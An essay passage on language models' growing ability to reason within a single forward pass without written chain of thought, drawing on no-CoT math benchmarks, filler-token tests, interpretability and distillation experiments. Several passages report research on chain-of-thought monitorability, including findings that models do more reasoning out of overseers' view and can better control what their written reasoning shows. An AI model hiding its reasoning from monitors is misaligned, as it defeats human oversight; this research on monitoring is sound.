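Models still score much lower on hard formal problems when developers switch off written reasoning, but their scores without it are no longer low and have risen quickly. The most detailed public measurements come from Ryan Greenblatt. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt gave a range of models 907 fairly easy competition math problems and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right this way, and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

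The prompts contained ten example problems, each followed by only its numerical answer, and an instruction to reply with just a number. For the Claude models, Greenblatt also wrote the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so that the number had to come next. A long number can be more than one token, so the model sometimes needs a few forward passes to answer, but it doesn't write out any working.

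Suitable problems were hard to find because so many are in models' training data. On well-known collections such as past AIME papers, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without reasoning, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that works out its answers should fail more often as the problems get harder, so Greenblatt took the flat pattern as a sign of memorization and discarded those collections. About 600 of the 907 problems come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions, and about 40 from a tournament held after the model's training data ends. Across the 907 problems, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty increased.

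Opus 4.5 correctly found the area of a symmetrical trapezoid with two sides of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. This requires noticing that a side, a diagonal and the base form a right triangle, which makes the height 30 × 40 / 50 = 24 cm. Each side then covers 18 cm of the base, so the top is 50 − 36 = 14 cm and the area is 24 × 32 = 768 cm². The model has to do all of this, or something equivalent, before it writes the first digit. Opus 4.5 failed to correctly count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. There are only eight, but the obvious way to find them is to go through the cases.

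To express such results in human terms, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME. You can then fit a curve to the model's success rate, such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the estimated human time, k is how steeply success falls as problems get longer, and h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time. In a companion post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt put h at about 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and estimated that it had been doubling about every nine months.

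Nobody timed any students, so the accuracy of the 3.5-minute figure depends on Opus 4.5's guesses about how long they would take. The doubling time is more robust. If Opus 4.5 overestimates every solution time by 50%, all the horizons are too long by the same factor and the trend doesn't change. The trend would change if the guesses were less accurate for long problems than for short ones.

### More room but no more steps

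Greenblatt also tested filler tokens by putting the numbers 1 to 300 between the problem and the model's answer. This raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Three hundred words of dummy Latin worked equally well, as did repeating the problem five times.

Earlier models couldn't do this. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman had trained small transformers to use a row of dots to solve artificial problems that they couldn't solve without the dots. But the networks learned it only from training designed for the purpose, and the language models of the time gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions. Greenblatt's results on generated arithmetic problems, with five to seven operations each, show the change:

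| Model | Problem only | Problem repeated 10 times | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain, so the ability had existed for well over a year before Greenblatt described it. Gemini 3 Pro's drop in the last column may be an artefact. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong.

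Filler adds columns to the grid of tokens and layers but no rows, as in the theorems on padding. One of the arithmetic problems is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. The network can work out 77 + 56 = 133 in one column while another works on −35 × 23 = −805. But the rest is a chain. Dividing −805 by 30 gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting −1,901 from 133 gives 2,034. Five of the six operations have to come one after another, and no amount of filler shortens that sequence. Extra columns can still make each operation easier, for example by calculating the parts of a product side by side.

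Repeating the problem may also help because every token in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. In the first copy, a token can draw only on the text before it, so the network processes "77" without information about how the number will be used. This might explain why repeats helped weaker models more reliably than filler did, though Greenblatt didn't test the explanation.

The benefit is modest. For models that can use repeats, Greenblatt estimated it at roughly 0.4 doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of 1.3, which the nine-month doubling trend produces in less than four months. The benefit also levels off. Opus 4.5 scored 51.5% with filler up to 1,000 and 50.2% with filler up to 3,000. So a lack of room explains only a little of the gap between 45% and 90.6%, and a lack of consecutive steps probably explains most of the rest.

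In pretraining, the author's words can serve the same purpose as filler, because the network can start working out a result while it reads the easy tokens that come before it. Human text seldom contains a question followed by a count to 300, so a model that benefits from such a count has probably learned a more general skill of continuing to work on a question while it reads whatever comes next.

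### Combining stored facts

Questions that combine facts involve less calculation than competition problems, so they test a different part of the same ability. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as what the state flower is of the Nth state to join the US, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Answering takes three lookups (or "hops"), and the second and third each need the result of the one before.

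Greenblatt tried to write questions that a model couldn't answer by guessing or by recalling a memorized answer. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time, and the facts are unrelated enough that texts rarely mention them together. A phrase like "17th US president" was too easy, because "Andrew Johnson" follows it in so many texts that a model hardly has to look anything up.

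| Model | Two lookups | Two, with filler | Three lookups | Three, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right, and no model did much better than chance on the four-step ones. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because the service Greenblatt used might sometimes have let the model reason without returning the reasoning.

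A bet from January 2023 allows a clean comparison between steps done in parallel and steps done in sequence. The AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he set two test questions to be settled by 2026. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A network can look up 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered 168 in all 128 attempts. The harder question asks which element's atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. The model has to add 76 and 6 and then look up element 82, which is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 never did so.

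The same thing happened on larger sets of similar questions. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it only had to add two facts, but 7.3% when it also had to name the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 89% and 36%. An extra lookup at the end lowers accuracy far more than an extra fact at the beginning, even though people would find the lookup trivial.

The number of layers isn't the only limit on how many facts a model can chain together. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the problem, Opus 4.5 made two or three lookups in a row perfectly and four with over 75% accuracy. It has enough layers for four lookups when it can copy each result from the prompt, so something about retrieving facts from its own weights makes them harder to chain.

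A likely cause is where the network stores its facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Eden Biran and colleagues, examined models completing phrases like "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". The early layers identified John Lennon, and only later layers began to retrieve his spouse. By then the computation had sometimes passed the layers that store that fact. The researchers copied the intermediate result from a later layer into an earlier one, and in up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong, at least one placement produced the right answer. An ordinary pass can't do this, because information only moves from earlier layers to later ones.

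When a model correctly combines two real facts, it may have already seen the combination in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that no text in their earlier training could contain the answer. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining, but they failed when both facts were invented.

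So a network can reliably recall two facts and still be unable to combine them in one pass. Pretraining presents a real fact in thousands of sentences and connections, which may make it usable in other calculations in a way that a short round of extra training doesn't. If so, models should be best at combining the lemmas and definitions that mathematicians use all the time, and much worse with a result that appeared in only one paper.

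### Looking inside a pass

Test scores don't show how a model reached its answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked for recognizable features in the network's internal numbers, then strengthened or suppressed some of those features to see whether the output changed as expected.

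The model used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results combined near the top of the network to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the units and carrying the one.

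The description presumably comes from texts that explain addition, but the method doesn't resemble the carrying taught in schools, which works from right to left, one column at a time. Training on finished sums seems to have produced a shorter method that does the parts in parallel. This is a small example of a network replacing a series of human steps with a calculation that fits into one pass, although adding two-digit numbers takes a person seconds, not hours.

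Lindsey and colleagues also asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, its answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step. It also had a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", an association that a model can learn from texts that mention both cities. Composition and recall can thus contribute to the same answer, which makes it hard to classify a correct answer as one or the other.

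In their best-known example, the model was given a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit". A poet might try several lines before finding one that leads to a good rhyme, but the printed couplet doesn't include the failed attempts. The model has learned to choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

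Later research suggests that such planning grows with model size but remains limited. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, examines Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Those that plan have features representing a word they are about to use, such as "accountant", and these features make them write "an" instead of "a" before it. In rhyming couplets, models often chose a rhyme early, but even the larger ones rarely planned the words leading up to it. The models studied are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results may understate what a model like Opus 4.5 can do.

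### The jump to 40 minutes

Extrapolating Greenblatt's trend to nine months after Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 7 minutes. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, published a much higher estimate in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

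Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes 2.7 doublings, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The two series aren't directly comparable, because AISI's problems and methods differ from Greenblatt's, and the human times in both are estimates. Astra's horizon would also look much longer than it is if some of the harder problems had leaked into its training data with their answers, because a few long problems strongly affect the top of the curve. On the collections that Greenblatt rejected, Opus 4.5 would have looked far better at mental mathematics than it was.

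But a jump in direct answers fits Baert's finding that Astra could do unusually long chains of mental arithmetic. The reported recurrent depth may have contributed. Better pretraining may have too, since the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026.

As a result, written reasoning will show overseers less of what a model is thinking. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than the team anticipated.

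A student's brain takes 480,000 consecutive neural steps in forty minutes, at 200 a second. Even with twice the depth of GPT-4, Astra has nowhere near that many layers. If the estimate is about right, the model reaches the answer in far fewer consecutive steps than a student does. Recognizing the type of problem would account for some of the difference.

### Reasoning, recall or arithmetic

Each of these results could reflect reasoning that fits into a pass, recall of similar problems, or nothing more than better mental arithmetic.

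The simplest explanation for Greenblatt's results is that filler and repeats help models do arithmetic. Filler and repeats helped most on pure arithmetic, and many of the competition problems require only basic algebra followed by a calculation. Greenblatt says the results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, which would also help on word problems if the model gets stuck on the arithmetic.

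Better arithmetic doesn't explain the overall progress very well. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, accuracy on generated arithmetic rose by only 2.8 points, from 44.0% to 46.8%, but accuracy on the competition problems rose by 8.2 points, from 37.0% to 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 points worse than Opus 4 at arithmetic but only 2 points worse at the competition problems. The questions about state flowers and Nobel prizes require no arithmetic beyond adding a number to 1900.

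Recall is harder to dismiss. Accuracy falls smoothly as problems get harder, which rules out that Opus 4.5 memorized most of the answers, but the training data also contains more problems similar to the easy ones. A model that has seen hundreds of trapezoids with a hidden right triangle doesn't have to discover the triangle. It still has to apply the method to new numbers, so it isn't recalling an answer. An experienced student does something similar, as does an expert in the five-minute part of their work.

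The claim about finished text concerns the hours in which an author doesn't yet know what to do. A problem that takes a trained student 3.5 minutes mostly calls for a familiar method, so solving it in one pass shows that a pass can carry out a method of several steps, but is little evidence about whether a pass can replace the search for one. Problems that take 40 minutes are more likely to involve some searching, so the result for Astra matters more if it holds up, though these problems can also take that long because the calculation is long.

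The best evidence for reasoning comes from experiments where researchers know that recall can't supply the whole answer. Models combined invented facts with real ones, and replacing Texas with California inside the network changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. These experiments show that a single pass can contain intermediate reasoning steps. But they involve only two or three steps, so they don't show that models reason this way on every problem they get right.

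All three explanations probably apply to the competition problems. A model could solve the trapezoid problem by recognizing a familiar type, combining a few steps and doing some quick arithmetic. A test could separate the explanations by using problems with new structures as well as new numbers, and by timing actual students on them.

### Where the ability comes from

Models could have learned to answer without written reasoning either by predicting text or through later training, such as reinforcement learning. Most available evidence favours text prediction.

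Researchers at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without a chain of thought when the pretrained network they start from has a lower perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data instead increased how well models can control what their written reasoning contains. The perplexity result agrees with the correlation that draganover found.

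Greenblatt's arithmetic scores provide a small natural experiment, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to reason at length and did not train GPT-4.1 that way. With its reasoning off, GPT-5.1 got 15.7% of the problems right, against 15.8% for GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning didn't make GPT-5.1 better at mental arithmetic. You would expect this if the training rewarded answers that came after written reasoning, because the model could always write the calculation down.

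OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result. Researchers pretrained a series of increasingly deep and wide models, using up to a hundred times as much computation as for the smallest, and then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its thinking was easier to follow. Larger pretrained models thus seem to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. But the researchers trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend. They also compared different stages of two large reinforcement learning runs and found that the models' reasoning didn't become materially harder to monitor, so training at that scale doesn't seem to have made the models leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

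Later training could still affect how much a model can do without written reasoning. Limiting or penalizing long reasoning encourages a model to do more in each pass, and the OpenAI researchers list this as one way reinforcement learning might reduce what monitors can see. Fine-tuning can also determine whether a model uses an ability when asked for a direct answer.

Besides finished human text, pretraining data also contains worked solutions, textbooks that spell out every step, tables of answers and, increasingly, exercises written by other models. A lower perplexity can come from more data, a larger network or a better architecture, and each of these could improve direct answers without the model learning anything from proofs whose authors left out their working. Measuring how much such proofs contribute would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one on finished proofs and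 one on proofs with the missing thinking restored, and comparing how well each answers new problems without writing out its reasoning.

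## Can slow reasoning be trained into a single pass on purpose?

In distillation, researchers run a slow process many times, record its results, and train a fast network to produce those results directly. The conditions are much better than in pretraining because researchers know exactly what the slow process is, they can run it as often as their computing budget allows, and the network doesn't have to learn anything else at the same time. If a network can't learn some kind of thinking this way, a similar network is unlikely to learn it from finished text. Success is weaker evidence that pretraining can teach the same thinking, because text may lack whatever made the distillation work.

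### Game programs that learn from a search

The longest-running experiments of this kind are in board games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero. It learned Go by repeatedly distilling its own search:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win.
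2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, most of them starting with promising moves. The more often the search visits a move, the higher that move's new probability. The new probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own.
3. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Gradient descent then pulls the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimate towards the actual result.
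4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for a position is

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln pₐ

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, πₐ is the search's probability for move a, and pₐ is the network's. The second part is the log loss from pretraining, except that the target is a whole set of probabilities instead of one correct token. In every round, a single pass has to approximate the outcome of about 1,600 passes.

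After 40 days and 29 million games, the network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 using search. On this scale, a player who is 200 points ahead wins about 75% of the time. But with search and five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. By the usual formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against it.

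AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders, which are among the first things people learn about Go, much later than subtler ideas such as shape and influence. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and nearly every move is forced. Silver and colleagues were surprised by this delay but didn't test what caused it. One plausible reason is that a ladder can be dozens of moves long and each move depends on the one before, while shape is a pattern that a network can recognize all at once.

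*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) distilled Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, into a 16-layer transformer. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 24 years on one machine. The transformer then learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, it runs one pass for each of the roughly 30 legal moves and chooses the move with the best prediction.

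The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have relied on memory. It had a little help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's top moves when all of them were almost certain to win. Ruoss and colleagues added this step because the network treated a forced win in three moves and one in five as equally good, and sometimes switched between them without finishing the game.

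The table shows what search adds. The Go rating isn't comparable with the chess ratings, which come from a tournament between the programs.

| Program | One pass chooses the move | One pass per possible move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

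A gap of 412 points means Ruoss and colleagues' network would score about 9% against its teacher. Adding layers didn't seem to be a way to close the gap. In smaller versions that all had the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

The team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, adapted the transformer's design to chess. Their network, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), outperformed Ruoss and colleagues' network at a similar size while using less computation. It can recognize a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't be dislodged however long the game goes on. A search might have to follow many pointless moves to establish this. Another Leela network, BT4, has 15 layers and plays at grandmaster level with one pass per move. According to *Tracing the Thought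 of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100.

### Removing the working from a multiplication

Language models can learn from worked calculations in a similar way. Yuntian Deng and others call the result implicit chain of thought, because the model sees written steps in training but doesn't write any when it answers. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, did this with three networks:

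1. A teacher learned to write out the working before the answer.
2. A student learned to give the answer from a sample of the teacher's internal results, with one list of numbers for each layer, in place of the written working.
3. An emulator learned to predict those lists from the problem alone.
4. The researchers joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on final answers.

GPT-2 Medium got 2% of five-digit by five-digit multiplications right after ordinary training on answers, and 96% with this method. However, the method uses two networks to produce the answer, which takes somewhat more computation than an ordinary pass.

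A simpler method needs only one network. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write the working and the answer, such as "48 + 360" and then "408" for 12 × 34. They then deleted the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting at the beginning, while they kept training the model. By the end, it had to go straight from the problem to the answer.

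| Model and task | Trained on answers only | Working gradually removed | Working written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 × 4 digits | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K word problems | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% |

GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, and the written steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens. But most of those steps can happen in parallel, because multiplication is in TC0. The model also writes its answer one digit at a time, starting with the last, so it gets a new pass for each digit and can read the digits it has already written.

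The training was delicate. On seven-digit numbers, it failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per round of training instead of 8, or when they removed the end of the working first. On nine-digit numbers with a fast schedule, it could succeed or fail depending on the random starting conditions. Each model trained on numbers of only one length, so the scores don't show whether it could multiply longer ones. When trained the same way on eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't multiply them without writing out some of the working. With part of the working written out, it got over 70% right and answered four times as fast as when it wrote out all of it.

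### Why answers alone didn't teach multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied why training on answers alone fails. A two-layer network trained this way got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right, but it got 100% when training began with the working included and gradually removed it. A 12-layer network trained on answers alone also stayed below 1%, so having too few layers wasn't the problem.

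You can multiply 12 by 34 one digit at a time, starting from the right. The last digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens come to 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and carries a 1. The hundreds come to 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4, so the answer is 408. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, the total for position k is

ĉₖ = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ + ⌊ĉₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

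where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and the digit to write is the remainder after dividing ĉₖ by 10. In a four-digit multiplication, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten different products.

The successful network spread this work over the text. Its first layer calculated products of pairs of digits at different positions, and its second layer collected the ones it needed for the next digit of the answer. The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the digits at both ends, which depend on fewer products or are easier to estimate. It never learned the four middle digits, and its loss on them stopped falling even though they were the only digits left to learn.

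Bai and colleagues fixed this without having the network write out its working. They also trained it to predict ĉₖ from its internal results, and it then learned to multiply perfectly. So the network could represent the method, but gradient descent couldn't find it from the finished answers alone. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a line. When the products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeating one local step. But that network can run for as many steps as the problem needs, so it doesn't show what a fixed number of layers can compute.

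The word problems in Deng and colleagues' table were harder to compress than multiplication, although their working was only about 20 tokens of equations. Gradually removing the written working during training left Mistral 7B with 13 of the 30 percentage points of accuracy that the working had added, and Phi-3 with only 3 of 46. Multiplication always follows the same procedure, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of operations, and later equations often depend on earlier results. This difference probably matters more than the length of the working.

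### Distilling a model's own slow answers

In both of those methods, the model learned from the reasoning steps. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used only the results, which is closer to training on finished text. (Psychologists call deliberate thinking System 2 and automatic thinking System 1.) They had Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat answer each question several times with a slow method and kept only the answers on which the attempts agreed. They then discarded the reasoning and trained the same model to give those answers directly.

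| Task | Direct answers before | Slow method | Direct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer questions that contain a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge which of two replies is better (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Solve GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

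For the letters and coins, the slow method was to rephrase the question before answering. For the misleading opinions, the model rewrote the question without the opinion. To judge replies, it listed criteria, scored each reply on every criterion and combined the scores, which took over 2,000 tokens, while the distilled model needed four. The distilled model's agreement with people also rose from 28.1% to 72.4% on questions from a different collection.

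The distilled model could beat the slow method because it learned from selected answers. Without the selection, it scored 87.5% on the last-letters task instead of 98%. Practice without the slow method was enough for more than half of the model's improvement. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, selected in the same way, it reached 69.5%.

Distillation achieved nothing on the word problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that these need a different kind of reasoning, but they also trained on only 7,461 questions, and just 57% of the answers in that training set were right. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on the answers to 378,000 problems, with no working, and it got 13% right despite having about a six-hundredth as many parameters as Llama-2-70B. The distillation failure shows that a few thousand answers aren't enough, but we don't know what training on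 a few billion would do.

### Distilling thoughts about ordinary text

*Fast Quiet-STaR* comes closest to the conditions of pretraining. It builds on Quiet-STaR, in which a model writes a short thought before it predicts each token of ordinary text. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematical web pages, shortening the thoughts from 16 tokens to 12 and then to 8. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to predict the text without any thoughts, judging its predictions against the loss of the 8-token version.

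Mistral 7B's average score on four tests rose from 32.0% to 41.0%, and its answers took no longer than before. It scored 41.7% with 8 thought tokens, so removing them lowered its score by only 0.7 points. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 48.7% to 54.4%, slightly more than with 8 thought tokens. Huang and colleagues also show that the gradual reduction matters, since Mistral scored only 34.5% when it trained with 8 thought tokens from the start.

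It is less clear that the models learned to compress reasoning. The baseline was the original models, which had no extra training on the web pages. Mistral improved most on common-sense questions (from 35.4% to 49.2%), where Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning hardly helps. The models may simply have become better at multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, the probability Mistral assigned to the correct answer rose from 4.9% to 9.6%.

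More recent methods mostly allow the model a few hidden steps, as in Meta's COCONUT, and try to teach it what each step should contain. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains every hidden step separately, which makes training more stable than using only the final answer. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) found that a model's internal results during written reasoning vary in only a few independent ways, so they train the student to match the teacher's overall pattern instead of every number. Their method comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning on mathematics problems, and it improves most clearly on problems that take many steps. But they also report that implicit methods still often do worse than written reasoning. A model with hidden steps also gets more than one pass between the question and the answer.

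### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano proposed a way to train AI that would need this kind of compression to work over and over. The aim is to train models for tasks that are too hard for a person to do or even to judge, such as making economic policy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the method iterated amplification:

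1. A person receives a question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers. This is the amplification step, because the person and the copies together can do more than the model alone.
3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly. This is the distillation step.
4. The person now has a better model to help with harder questions.

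If every question splits into three, after ten rounds the model has to replace a tree with 3¹⁰ (59,049) questions at the bottom, using the same number of layers as in the first round.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, using a simple program in place of the person. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the model must work out where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. If the model can handle 32 applications, asking it twice, the second time starting from its first answer, gives the result of 64. Models trained this way learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other models needed tens of millions of correct answers.

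These tasks suit the method because each splits neatly and needs only a few levels of splitting. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems. They also expect solving the pieces separately will often be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole, so they rely on the model to find its own way of solving the problem.

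*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares such a loop to AlphaGo Zero's training, with the search corresponding to amplification. That training took AlphaGo Zero from random moves to superhuman play, but the finished network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker without its search than with it. The loop stalls when the network can't absorb any of what the search adds. A Go program can still use its search in actual games, but a model that replaces a tree of 59,049 questions is useful only if it keeps most of the tree's ability.

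Distillation can also lose the reasons for trusting an answer. In the amplification step, a person can read every question and see how the answers fit together. The trained model gives only the result, and it may have learned a different method that agrees with the amplified process on the training questions but goes wrong elsewhere. A commenter on Christiano's essay thought making distillation safe was the hardest challenge of the whole approach. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one response, in which the person oversees the new model while it trains, with help from the current model.

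### Why ordinary text is a weaker teacher

The successes mostly involve recognizing a pattern, such as a strong chess position or the better of two replies, or carrying out one short procedure, such as joining the last letters of words. Networks have also learned multiplication, which has much longer working, but the procedure is fixed and most of it can be done in parallel. They have had much more trouble with word problems, and even the best game networks still play far better with search. Looking for a lemma is usually more like word problems or game search, because the author has no fixed procedure and each step depends on what the last attempt showed.

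Finished text also lacks the controlled, gradual removal of working that helped the distillation succeed. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network learned to multiply when the working was removed gradually, but failed when it was trained only on answers. A proof that leaves out the author's working resembles the answer-only training. Some texts do spell out steps that others skip, as when a textbook proves in a page what a research paper covers in a line, so pretraining includes a rough version of gradual removal. But nothing controls the order or pace, and in Deng and colleagues' experiments, doubling the pace made the training fail.

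A published proof also gives no ratings for the steps its author rejected. Ruoss and colleagues tested how much such ratings matter in chess. Small networks that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks that learned its estimates for every move. Most of the difference came from the number of examples, since each position has about 30 estimates but only one best move.

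In AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification, the teacher also improves along with the student. The search starts from the network's own guesses, so its results are always somewhat better than what the network can do alone. In pretraining, a text may depend on an hour of its author's work, and that amount stays the same however weak the model is. The variety of the training text partly makes up for this. In a large enough collection, some omitted steps will be just beyond the model's current ability, and those are the ones it can learn from. This helps with standard methods, which recur in many texts, but hardly with a search that only one author ever made.

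## How much better does a model predict text if it may think first?

You can test how much a single pass leaves undone by stopping a human text partway through, letting a model write a thought based only on what it has read so far, and checking whether it then gives the author's next token a higher probability. The thought adds no new information, because it comes only from the text and the model's weights. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quiet-STaR* that an optimal language model would gain nothing from it. If a real model predicts better after the thought, the single pass had left out something that more computation could supply.

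Models need training before thinking helps them predict text, and this training can also improve their predictions in other ways, for example by making them familiar with a certain kind of text. A fair test therefore needs a second model that trains just as much on the same text but predicts without thinking first. Most published experiments lack this comparison or make it only on test questions.

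### Short thoughts at every token

Zelikman and colleagues continued the training of Mistral 7B on web pages about mathematics, with three additions:

1. After every token of the page, the model writes a few short thoughts, typically 8 to 16 tokens long.
2. The model predicts the author's next tokens both with and without the thought. A small extra network, the mixing head, decides how much weight each prediction gets.
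3. A thought earns a reward if it gives the author's next few tokens a higher log-probability than the thoughts at that place do on average. Training makes such thoughts more likely.

The mixing head is there because a pretrained model's thoughts make its predictions worse at first. When Zelikman and colleagues left it out, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts.

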